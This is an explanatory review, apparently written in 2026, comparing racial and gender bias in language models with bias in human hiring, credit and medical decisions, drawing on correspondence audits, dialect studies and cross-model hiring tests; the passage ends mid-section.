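# Racial and gender bias in generative AI compared with human decision-makers

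## How bias is defined and measured in people and in models

Generative models are AI systems that produce text or images. The most widely used are large language models, which produce text. Organisations now use or test them for decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview or a loan, and which patient in an emergency department a doctor should see first. Social scientists have spent decades measuring how far race and gender sway people who make these decisions, and the same experiments work on a model with small changes. Researchers can therefore test fairly precisely whether a model treats race and gender differently from the way a person does when both assess the same applicant or patient.

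Researchers hold roughly three views on how bias in models compares with bias in people. The first is that models are at least as biased as people. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five models résumés with identical work histories and found that every model, on average, estimated a higher salary for the male version. The second is that newer models reverse the human pattern. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models. The only one from 2023 favoured applicants with White-sounding names, while each later one either favoured Black-sounding names or showed no clear gap. The third is that much of the measured bias comes from the test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five current models job, credit and medical files that differed only in the name, and none of the 36 planned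 demographic comparisons was significant after statistical correction.

In simple name-swapping tests of hiring decisions, recent models rarely show the human preference for White applicants, and the gaps they do show are mostly small. Whether this holds outside such tests is much less clear.

### What counts as bias

Audits of people and of models both define bias narrowly, as a change in the decision when only the person's race or gender changes. Economists call this direct discrimination, which *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2024) describes as the effect of a protected characteristic on an individual's action when all other relevant factors stay fixed.

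The definition does not depend on motive, and it covers gaps that favor either group. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004), which set out a definition for social scientists, concentrated on treatment that harms racial minorities and put discrimination against White people outside its scope. This made sense for the human evidence of the time, but it would not cover a model that prefers Black applicants, so recent studies count gaps in either direction.

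An employer who rejects everyone with an arrest record may hire fewer Black applicants without considering race. The Council uses this example to illustrate what US law calls disparate impact, as opposed to disparate treatment, where race itself affects the decision. Auditors of hiring software often look only at outcomes, checking for adverse impact, which is a markedly lower selection rate for one group. US guidance flags a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's. But real applicants differ in much besides race, and a gap in selection rates can reflect those other differences too.

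An experiment by Bohren and colleagues shows how much bias in the narrow sense can differ from the total disparity between groups. They put male or female names on fictitious résumés and had a language model write a recommendation letter for each. Then they asked real hiring managers how likely they would be to hire each candidate, and at what wage. Managers proposed wages 21% higher for men with letters written for men than for women with letters written for women. When the women had the men's letters instead, the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The managers showed almost no bias in the narrow sense. The gap came from the wording of the letters, so an audit of the managers alone would have missed it. More generally, Lang and Kahn-Lang Spitzer (2020) write in *Race Discrimination* that economists have substantial evidence that discrimination exists but know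 little about how much of the disparity between groups it explains.

Stereotyped associations are not bias in this sense either, though they may lead to it. The National Research Council left attitudes and beliefs out of its definition because a person can hold a prejudice and still treat applicants evenly. Similarly, a model may link women with caring words and men with leadership words in its writing and still give both the same score. Conversely, Keita and colleagues cite work by Bai and others in which models that passed explicit tests for bias still showed stereotypes when they compared two candidates.

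Finally, a decision can be unbiased and still be bad. Hiring by coin toss, for example, treats every race alike but does nothing to identify qualified applicants. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) therefore tests for bias and accuracy separately, using two datasets. The first has no right answers and is used only to test whether scores change when the applicant's group changes. The second labels each résumé as a fit or not a fit for a job, and is used to test whether the scores predict those labels.

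### Taste and statistics

Economists have two standard explanations for why an employer would treat equal applicants unequally. In taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker modelled, the employer, customers or co-workers dislike dealing with a group, and the employer acts on that dislike at some cost. In statistical discrimination, an idea that goes back to Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow, the employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be and uses race or gender as a clue, even if nobody dislikes the group. In a later version, the employer gives less weight to the same credential when it comes from one group, believing that it is a less precise signal of productivity for that group.

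Both are bias under the narrow definition because the decision changes with race alone. The statistical guess may be accurate on average, but acting on it still treats two otherwise identical applications differently.

Neither explanation of human discrimination fits a language model neatly, since a model has no customers to keep or colleagues to placate, but researchers can look for the same pattern in its decisions. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, found that models gave women and Black candidates more credit than others for the same general skills, and marked them down more when a résumé listed no work experience. They read this as consistent with statistical discrimination, but leave open whether the inferences behind it are accurate, which an audit alone cannot establish.

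### The correspondence audit

The standard way to detect direct discrimination is a correspondence audit, in which researchers send out otherwise identical applications under names that signal different races or genders and compare the replies. Bertrand and Mullainathan ran the best-known one in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002 and reported it in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004).

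The researchers used written job applications to avoid the problems of household surveys and in-person tests. Surveys leave out much of what employers see, so two workers who look alike to a researcher may look different to the person hiring. Some earlier researchers had sent pairs of trained actors to interviews, but no two actors are identical, and the actors knew the study's purpose, which could affect how they behaved.

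Bertrand and Mullainathan took real résumés from job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and sorted them into a stronger and a weaker pool. They added a few extras to the stronger ones, such as a certificate, an honour or a foreign language. They used Boston résumés in Chicago and Chicago résumés in Boston, replacing the schools and employers with local ones, so that the fictitious applicants would not resemble actual job seekers too closely.

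The researchers used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to find first names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked 30 people in public places in Chicago about each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records, because many respondents did not associate them with Black people.

The researchers usually sent four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, in response to each suitable advertisement in the Sunday newspapers. They randomly gave one résumé in each pair a Black-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name. Each combination of race, sex, city and résumé quality had its own voicemail number, and the researchers matched each message to the résumé that prompted it. In total, they sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 advertisements.

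The names were assigned to résumés at random, so the two groups were otherwise closely matched. A college degree appeared on 72% of the résumés in each group, and average experience was 7.86 years in one and 7.83 in the other. A difference in replies too large to be due to chance must therefore come from the names.

### Gap, ratio and log ratio

Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, with 2,435 résumés in each group. The simplest summary is the callback gap, the difference between the two rates in percentage points:

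9.65 − 6.45 = 3.20 points, in favour of White-sounding names.

Dividing one rate by the other gives a ratio. White over Black is 9.65 / 6.45 = 1.50, which is where the familiar "50 percent more callbacks" comes from. Black over White is 6.45 / 9.65 = 0.67, or a third fewer. These describe the same fact and sound quite different, which is one reason researchers often take the natural logarithm. The log discrimination ratio is

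ln(6.45 / 9.65) ≈ −0.40,

and turning the fraction over only changes the sign, to +0.40. Zero means equal rates.

The choice between points and ratios matters more for models than it did for people, because models say yes far more often. The employers of 2001 called back fewer than one applicant in ten. The five models in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test shortlisted 56%. Suppose some employer or model showed the same 3.20-point gap at that level:

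| | White-sounding names | Black-sounding names | Gap, favouring White-sounding names | Black rate over White rate | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston and Chicago, 2001–02 | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.20 points | 0.67 | −0.40 |
| Hypothetical, high callback rate | 59.20% | 56.00% | 3.20 points | 0.95 | −0.06 |

The two are equally biased in percentage points, but on the log scale the second has about a seventh of the bias of the first. The difference in points is the number of applicants in a hundred who lose an interview, while the ratio measures how much a name proportionally reduces an applicant's chances. A model can therefore be "as biased as" human employers on one scale but not on the other.

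Readers also need to know which group a positive bias score favours, because studies use opposite conventions. Gao and colleagues subtract the Black rate from the White rate, so a positive number means that White-sounding names did better. Wang and colleagues put the historically disadvantaged group in the numerator, so a positive number means that women or Black candidates did better.

Bertrand and Mullainathan also varied the quality of the résumés. A White-sounding name raised callbacks about as much as eight more years of experience. Moving from a weaker to a stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for White-sounding names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black-sounding names, an increase that was not statistically significant. Neither taste-based nor statistical discrimination easily explains this difference. An employer with a distaste for Black workers loses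 more by rejecting a strong applicant than a weak one, and an employer who uses race to predict productivity should learn more from a good credential when expectations were low to begin with. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that some employers may have stopped reading when they saw a Black-sounding name.

The experiment has several weaknesses, most of which Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge. It measured callbacks rather than job offers or wages, and it covered only newspaper advertisements, which were one of several ways to find work. Names also suggest race without stating it, so some employers may have missed the signal, and others may have reacted to the social class they inferred from the name. To test the class explanation, Bertrand and Mullainathan looked up how educated the mothers of children with each name tended to be. If class drove the gap, names with better-educated mothers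 should have drawn more callbacks, but the relation was weakly negative in all four groups of names. Class could still explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Putting a model in the employer's place

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), by Johann Gaebler and colleagues, was an early proposal to audit language models this way. It used applications for teaching posts in a large school district. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, the researchers turned to this method because a check for adverse impact had shown some disparities, but too imprecisely to support strong conclusions. Changing only names and pronouns gave more precise results.

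In the version by Gao and colleagues, the advertisement is a real job posting, cut down to firm, title, place and date. In place of an employer, a model receives a prompt (its input text) telling it to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether the candidate should get a phone screen. The résumé is a structured profile with schools, past jobs and a name. The researchers gave each profile to the model twice, once with a Black-sounding name and once with a White-sounding one, for 24,024 pairs per model.

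This comparison is cleaner than any that could be made in Boston. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send different résumés to each advertisement and compare averages. A model that handles each request separately can be given the same résumé under both names, because its first answer can't affect its second. Only the pairs in which the two answers differ provide information about bias. GPT-3.5-turbo, a long-superseded OpenAI model from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It said yes only to the White-sounding name in 953 of them and only to the Black-sounding name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a callback gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White-sounding names. If race made no difference, the 1,396 pairs would split close to evenly, and chance is extremely unlikely to produce a split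 this uneven.

Bias can also be measured with scores, which pick up smaller differences than yes-or-no decisions, but those differences must be converted into differences in outcomes to show their practical effect. In a study summarised in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues asked five models of that period to score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black men about 0.30 points below White men with the same qualifications. With a cutoff at 80, which roughly 35% of applicants reached, that gap lowered Black men's chance of advancing by 1.4 percentage points.

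Wang and colleagues instead used a forced choice, in which the model must pick one of two different résumés. Here a log ratio of +0.119 in favour of women means that a woman is chosen over an equally qualified man about 53 times in 100. The Boston employers faced a slightly different decision, since they could call both applicants or neither. Vohra and Ravikiran added a ranking of four candidates, with ties allowed.

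Tests in formats like these can give conflicting results even for a single model. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points when it answered yes or no, while An and colleagues found that it gave women higher scores. The two studies also used different résumés and prompts, so the format may not be the only cause. Martin Lukk's *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how models allocate charitable aid, varied the format on purpose and reports that it can change the direction of the measured bias.

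Studies also differ in how they signal race or gender. Some use a name, which is an indirect cue. Others state the group outright, as Wang and colleagues did with a short block of personal details in each résumé. When testing a model, researchers can easily change more than they intend. The résumés in Keita and colleagues' study included a name, a title such as Mr. or Mrs., pronouns and a line on memberships, but also descriptions that matched gender stereotypes, so a "decisive" man might be compared with an "empathetic" woman. When the researchers separated these cues, the name, title and pronouns accounted for between a third and three fifths of the salary gap in favour of men in the cases where they had a detectable effect. The adjectives and phrases accounted for the rest. By the narrow definition, only the effect of the name, title and pronouns is gender bias.

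A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. Researchers can measure this variation by rerunning the prompt, whereas they cannot ask a hiring manager to judge the same résumé afresh fifty times. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. Gao and colleagues set it to zero and treat each decision as fixed, but Vohra and Ravikiran caution that zero temperature does not guarantee identical answers. Some studies therefore rerun unchanged prompts to find the noise floor, the amount by which answers vary when nothing has changed, before attributing a difference to race.

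A matched task is one that people and models do in the same or nearly the same form, and the human baseline is the bias measured in people on that task. In medicine, the usual matched task is a vignette, a short written or filmed case about which a doctor or model must make a decision. In hiring, the Boston and Chicago figures are the most famous baseline, though later and larger audits found smaller gaps. Even a perfect match has a limit, which *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes: changing the attribute captures its influence within the model, not causation in the real world.

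### Pre-training and post-training

A language model learns in two stages, which may push its bias in different directions. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, most of which people wrote for other purposes. A pre-trained model can continue a document but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to do so and to conform to norms its developer has chosen. Some papers call this second stage alignment and the resulting model an instruction-tuned model. The chatbots the public uses have been through both stages.

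Pre-training text can carry the prejudices of the people who wrote it. Post-training data is much smaller, and some of it deals with prejudice directly. Wang and colleagues counted about 110,000 safety examples in the post-training data of Olmo-3, a model whose developers have published all of its training data. About 5.8% of these examples mention gender and 5.1% mention race.

Researchers compare models before and after post-training to find out what each stage of training contributes. Wang and colleagues compared ten matched pairs, and *Monocultural Biases* (2026) covers both versions of ten open models from 2025 or later. In Wang and colleagues' study, race and gender had only small effects on the pre-trained models' choices, but education, skills and experience also had almost no effect. A statistical measure of how well the résumés' contents explained the choices was near zero before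 post-training and 0.29 after. A model that barely responds to qualifications may fail to respond to race for the same reason, so its small racial gap is weak evidence that pre-training left it fair.

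## The case that models are as biased as people or more so

Language models learn some human prejudice in pre-training. Post-training then teaches them to avoid overt prejudice, such as agreeing that one race is lazier than another, but it does so largely through examples, few of which cover unstated prejudice. A model may therefore answer every direct question about race without showing prejudice and still discriminate when race is signaled only indirectly, for instance by dialect.

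If this view is right, good results on tests that state a person's race are only weak evidence against it, because developers train models to avoid that kind of failure. Its supporters have to show that indirect cues trigger bias, that this bias changes decisions, and that it is at least as large as the bias of people doing the same thing. They have good evidence for the first, some for the second and very little for the third.

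### Résumé ranking in 2024

The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) describes an experiment by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan, who put 120 first names on more than 550 real résumés and had three models rank them for over 500 job listings. The models favoured White-associated names in 85% of the tests and Black-associated names in 9%. They favoured men's names in 52% and women's in 11%. Black men's names did worst. No test favoured them over White men's names, and the models favoured Black women's names over them in 67% of tests and the reverse in 15%.

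These percentages show how often one group came out ahead, not by how much, so they can't be compared with a callback gap. Wilson and Caliskan also tested text-matching models, not chatbots. A text-matching model turns a résumé and a job description into two lists of numbers and scores how similar the lists are, without writing an answer. It hasn't had a chatbot's training in how to talk about race. The result is good evidence that models learn prejudice from text, but weak evidence about the chatbots employers use now. The one chatbot from 2023 in Gao and colleagues' hiring test also favoured White-sounding and male names, but only slightly.

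### The same message in two dialects

Sociolinguists have long used a method called the matched guise, in which listeners hear a message in two dialects and judge the speaker each time. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted this method to test language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). Without mentioning race in the prompts, they compared African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammatical rules, with Standard American English. One example begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its standard version begins "I am so happy".

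The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard English. People who write in different dialects also tend to write about different things, so a second test used 2,000 unpaired tweets from each dialect, with broadly the same results. The researchers tested twelve versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All are now old, and the most recent dates from 2023.

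The researchers put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded how probable the model made various adjectives as the next word. For an adjective *x* and *n* pairs of tweets, the score is

q(x) = (1/n) × Σ ln [ P(x after the African American English tweet) / P(x after the standard tweet) ].

If "lazy" is twice as probable after the dialect version of every tweet, its score is ln 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference, and a negative score means the word is more probable after the standard English version. The score is a log discrimination ratio that uses word probabilities instead of callback rates.

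The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, three studies from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which American students picked the five words from a list that best described an ethnic group. Other researchers repeated the exercise in 2012. For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most strongly associated with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which the 1933 and 1951 students also had in their top five for African Americans. Agreement between the models and the students was highest for 1933 and fell with each later group, almost to chance for 2012. After taking into account how favourable people consider each adjective, Hofmann and colleagues concluded that the models' associations with the dialect were more negative than any human stereotype of African Americans ever recorded experimentally.

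When the prompt said "Black" or "White" outright, however, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave more favourable associations than the people surveyed in 2012 did.

The claim that models are worse than people depends on comparing the dialect scores with the student surveys, but the students reacted to the name of a group, while the models reacted to a tweet. When the models reacted to the name of a group, most of them showed less prejudice than the students. A fair comparison for the dialect scores would need people to judge the same tweets, which the study didn't include. People would very likely show some bias. In an experiment that Hofmann and colleagues cite, listeners judged a Black speaker giving an alibi to be more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when the speaker used African American English. But it is still unknown whether the models' bias is larger or smaller than people's.

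### Jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues then replaced the adjectives with occupations. The jobs least associated with African American English, such as psychologist, professor and economist, mostly require a degree. Those most associated with it included cook, soldier, guard, singer, musician and comedian. Jobs that scored 0.1 higher on association with African American English tended to rate about 0.8 points lower on a nine-point prestige scale, although the scores explained only 19% of the variation in prestige.

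Researchers also gave the models hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. When the crime was unspecified, the models convicted 68.7% of the time if the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

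These are decisions only in a limited sense. Hofmann and colleagues compared the probabilities of two words, such as "convicted" and "acquitted", corrected them for how probable each word was without any tweet, and counted the likelier one as the decision. The tweets were unrelated to any crime, and the researchers deliberately left out real evidence to isolate the effect of dialect, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap would remain if the models had a full case file.

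### What post-training changes

Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of training on human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which had none, with its successor GPT-3.5. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives tied to "Black" became more favourable, rising from 0.22 to 1.05. Those tied to African American English went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change well within chance. Larger models showed less prejudice than smaller ones when the prompt stated race, but more when it only contained the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues note that the common datasets for training on human feedback have no examples that teach a model to treat African American English and standard American English equally.

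That comparison covers one pair of models. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, had more control because they did the post-training themselves. They applied three common methods to Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, using human judgements of which answers were more helpful and less harmful. The model's associations with stated race shifted somewhat, but its associations with dialect kept the same overall pattern. This suggests that ordinary post-training leaves dialect bias largely unchanged, at least at the modest scale a university group can afford.

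However, the pattern differed from the one in Hofmann and colleagues' study. Llama 3 associated both the most unfavourable and the most favourable traits with African American English, and the neutral ones with standard English. Mistral, a French open model, showed a third pattern. Dialect associations therefore seem to persist through post-training, but they are not always uniformly negative.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

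In the broadest replication on recent models, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models read short texts and answered yes-or-no questions about the writer. One experiment varied only the writer's first name, and the other varied only the dialect. For the dialect experiment, Törnberg rewrote 15 self-introductions and 20 messages using nine documented grammatical features of African American English. The table gives the average change in "yes" answers, in percentage points.

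| Is the writer …? | Black name instead of a White name | African American English instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| hireable | 3.1 points more often | 30.5 points less often |
| self-disciplined | 6.0 points less often | 14.8 points less often |
| an educated speaker | 2.0 points less often | 68.8 points less often |
| professional in tone | 0.9 points less often | 77.4 points less often |

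All 19 models rated writers of African American English as less hireable than writers of standard English, and the gap was statistically significant in 14 of them. In one extreme case, Llama 4 Maverick linked 22% of the texts in African American English to prison, but none of the same texts in standard English. All 19 also rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names, though the difference was too small to be significant in any one model.

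A name is also an indirect cue, so indirectness alone can't explain why bias persists. Törnberg suggests that post-training corrects the biases auditors can easily see. Anyone can spot a lower score for Lakisha than for Emily on the same text, while a penalty for dialect is harder to notice. This is a guess that the experiment did not test, but it fits the results better than a simple distinction between stated and unstated race.

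The size of the dialect gap needs careful interpretation because the texts give the models little to judge. In one, the writer mentions little beyond enjoying quiet moments at home and liking routine, and the models rate "hireable" without being given a particular job. Switching dialect also changes many words, whereas switching a name changes only one. "Professional tone" partly describes the writing, and a human reader might well call the dialect version informal without thinking less of the writer. Informality doesn't excuse the gap in intelligence, which 16 of the 19 models attributed less often to writers of African American English, with an average gap of 17.9 points across all 19.

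Törnberg's prompts also mixed both dialects in batches of ten texts, which may have widened the gap. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate Hofmann and colleagues' paired tweets on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models saw one tweet at a time, they favoured standard English on nearly every trait, mostly by small to moderate amounts. When they saw both versions together, the gap usually grew. For DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open model, the average effect rose by about half. Choosing between candidates involves comparing them, so rating texts one at a time may understate the bias.

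Kondapally and colleagues also tried naming the dialect in the prompt. By Hofmann and colleagues' argument, naming it should trigger the model's training and reduce the bias. It increased the bias in two of the three models when they compared tweets side by side. When the models rated one tweet at a time, it reduced the bias somewhat in two of the three but did not remove it. The team then trained a small Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the gap on half of the twelve traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the gap grew on eight traits in side-by-side comparisons.

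### Race or class

Dialect is distinct from race, since two Black applicants may write differently, and one applicant may write differently to a friend and to an employer. African American English can suggest a writer's schooling, income or sense of how formal to be, as well as their race. On the narrow definition, a model that penalizes the dialect for those other reasons is not discriminating directly by race, and is closer to the employer who rejects everyone with an arrest record.

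Hofmann and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They also ran the test with Appalachian English, a regional American dialect whose speakers are mostly White, and with text full of errors. They concluded that a general bias against dialects or non-standard text could not adequately explain the stereotypes. Single features of African American English, such as "finna" for "about to", were enough to trigger the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features triggered them more strongly.

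Models can be very prejudiced against dialects that have little to do with race. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 350 passages in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Alemannic, along with standard German versions. One task required the models to assign two jobs, such as psychiatrist and farmworker, one to the dialect writer and the other to the standard German writer. GPT-5 Mini gave the dialect writer the job that needs less education about 95% of the time (a score of 0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means always). Scrambled standard German produced weaker associations than real dialect on nearly every trait, so the models were not just reacting to apparent mistakes. As in Kondapally and colleagues' side-by-side test, naming the dialect usually increased the bias.

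People also tend to see speakers of some German dialects as rural or uneducated, so the models are biased in the same direction as people. The models' bias shows that a large dialect penalty can arise without race, so status likely accounts for part of the penalty on African American English. None of these experiments varies the dialect while keeping the writer's stated race the same, which would help separate the effects of race and status.

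The distinction may matter little to the person affected, since a penalty on African American English falls mostly on Black people whatever its cause. Few people write résumés in dialect, but Hofmann and colleagues have in mind systems that screen applicants' social-media posts, where dialect would be much more common.

### Passing the open tests

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the same argument without using dialect in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*. They first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests, which it passed. When a question invited a stereotyped answer that the text didn't support, GPT-4 correctly replied 98% of the time that there was not enough information.

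They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words quickly and the researcher measures whether they are slower at some pairings than at others. A model has no comparable reaction time, so Bai and colleagues gave it a list of words and asked it to write one of two group labels after each. The score is

bias = (share of group A's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of group B's words that fit its stereotype) − 1.

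GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", which is the maximum possible bias score. On average across eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, 19 of 21 stereotypes appeared, including associations of women with home and the humanities and of men with careers and science.

The racial result is less clear than it looks, because "black" and "white" are colour words, and "black" has gloomy meanings that don't refer to people. Bai and colleagues found weaker associations when they used African or Arab names, and none with Asian or Hispanic names. They also warn against comparing their scores with human ones, since the human test measures reaction times and theirs measures choices.

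*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) compares people and models on the same word-association task. Earlier researchers had asked people for the first three words that came to mind for each of about 12,000 cue words, a hundred times per cue. Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku did the same. Abramski and colleagues linked each cue to its answers to form a network, one for people and one for each model. They then "activated" a word such as "woman", let the activation spread along the links, and measured how much reached words such as "compassionate" or "forceful". If "forceful" receives more activation from "man" than from "woman", the network contains the stereotype that men are more forceful.

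The models matched people on some biases and differed on others, which does not show that models are worse. Even the match is imperfect, since a word in Claude Haiku's network has 8 links on average, compared with 26 in the human network. This is probably because a hundred answers from one model vary less than answers from a hundred people.

The closest comparison with people on the open side of the argument is by Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*. They reran experiments that Cao and colleagues had published in 2019, using two models that are no longer current, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one, a man and a woman work at a hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. Participants estimate the chance that the man is the doctor, then learn that one of the two has performed surgery and estimate again. Bayes' rule gives the correct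 update:

odds after the news = odds before × (how often doctors perform surgery / how often nurses do).

Both people and the models did this well. Before the news, GPT-4o typically estimated a 73% chance that the man was the doctor, and Claude estimated about 67%.

In a later experiment, the same participants made estimates of this kind about a pilot and a flight attendant and then judged a stranger, Person X. Person X had heard that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. People's median ratings for how fair, just, accurate and intelligent the statement was ranged from 3 to 4 on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o's median was 2 on all four measures. Claude's was 1, the lowest possible, and it always gave a 1 for fairness and justice. People rated Person X's judgment more favorably when the job was butcher or construction worker, but the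 models did not.

Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, since the models condemn someone for reasoning as they do. The charge fits people better than it fits the models. In the hospital experiment, the models nearly always answered that nurses never perform surgery. If so, the man and the woman, having both performed surgery, are equally certain to be doctors, and Person X is wrong. People said that some nurses do perform surgery, so Person X is right by their own estimates.

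The experiment establishes that these models react more strongly than people do to an openly stated stereotype. That is the second step of the argument, which now has a proper human baseline, but it is not evidence that the models treat women worse.

### From associations to decisions

Psychologists still disagree about how well implicit tests predict what people do, so Bai and colleagues added a decision task. The model wrote short profiles of two people, then assigned each person one of two roles. GPT-4 tended to recommend the Black candidate for a secretarial job and the White candidate for an executive one. When it did the word sorting and the decision in one prompt, a one-point rise in the word-sorting score was associated with about 2.7 times the odds of a decision against the disadvantaged group. But the model's own stereotyped word list was in its context when it decided, which may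 explain some of the link.

The format also forced the model to give one candidate the lesser job. When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 judge one person at a time, the bias shrank. It approved of female students studying science 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities. Some bias remained, mostly in unfavourable roles. GPT-4 approved these roles for members of disadvantaged groups 85% of the time, compared with 59% for others.

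In Törnberg's study, 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, yet all 19 rated them as more hireable. Someone who had measured only the stereotype would have predicted the opposite hiring result. This makes it risky to infer decisions from word associations, and the scores from Bai and colleagues' sorting task and Abramski and colleagues' networks are evidence about associations only.

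The evidence on decisions is strongest for dialect, where models' hiring judgements, job assignments and mock verdicts all disadvantage speakers whom people are also prejudiced against. But the decisions were artificial, with no real vacancy or case file, and none of the studies had people make the same ones. The studies therefore show that models can be biased in the same direction as people, but not that their bias is as large or larger.

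## The case that newer models reverse the human pattern

Törnberg's 19 models heavily penalised African American English, yet all of them rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names. The second view of model bias builds on results like the one for names. When a résumé states race or gender or signals it by name, recent models tend to favour women and, less strongly, Black applicants, whereas human employers have favoured White applicants. Proponents of this view usually blame post-training, which they suspect taught models to avoid disadvantaging these groups but overcorrected. There is much better evidence for the direction of the bias than for this cause.

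### Fourteen models and one prompt

Gao and colleagues made the widest comparison across model generations. They created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs at large US firms, for a total of 24,024 pairs. They tested models from eight developers, dating from May 2023 to April 2026.

The test measures something like a snap judgement, because the researchers told the models to answer only "yes" or "no" and switched off reasoning for models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, which can otherwise reason at length before answering.

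Only GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023, favoured White-sounding names, by 2.12 percentage points. Of the thirteen later models, seven clearly favoured Black-sounding names, by between 0.61 and 3.01 points. Two more favoured them by about 0.4 points, but those results are not statistically significant after correcting for testing fourteen models. The remaining four showed no clear gap.

The statistical test behind these results is simple enough to work by hand. Of the 1,396 pairs that GPT-3.5 split, 953 went to the White-sounding name and 443 to the Black-sounding one. Without any effect of race, about 698 should have gone each way, with a standard deviation of about 19. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no answers, turns this into one number:

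(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

The 1 is a small correction needed because pairs are counted in whole numbers. If race made no difference, the result would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so 186 is far beyond what chance would produce. The table applies the same formula to four later models.

| Model | "Yes" only to the White-sounding name | "Yes" only to the Black-sounding name | Gap in points | Test result |
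|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 2.12, favouring White-sounding names | 186 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01, favouring Black-sounding names | 143 |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 193 | 354 | 0.67, favouring Black-sounding names | 47 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | 0.14, favouring Black-sounding names | 0.6 |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 511 | 895 | 1.60, favouring Black-sounding names | 104 |

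Swapping the name changed GPT-5.4-mini's answer for about 7% of applicants, more than for GPT-3.5, but the changes favoured each race almost equally often. Gemma 4 rarely changed its answer, but when it did, it favoured the Black-sounding name almost two-thirds of the time.

Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's gap is larger in percentage points than the 1.6-point gap Kline, Rose and Walters found in an audit of Fortune 500 employers. But GPT-3.5 approved 91% of applicants, so a Black-sounding name lowered an applicant's chances by only about 2%, compared with a third in Boston and Chicago. Llama 3.1 8B approved 42%, and a White-sounding name lowered an applicant's chances by about 7%. Measured as a ratio, the largest gap in the study favours Black-sounding names, but it is much smaller than the gap in Boston and Chicago.

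The gender test used 48,048 pairs for each of thirteen models. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other twelve favoured women, by amounts ranging from 0.18 points for Gemma 4 to 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from early 2024. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap.

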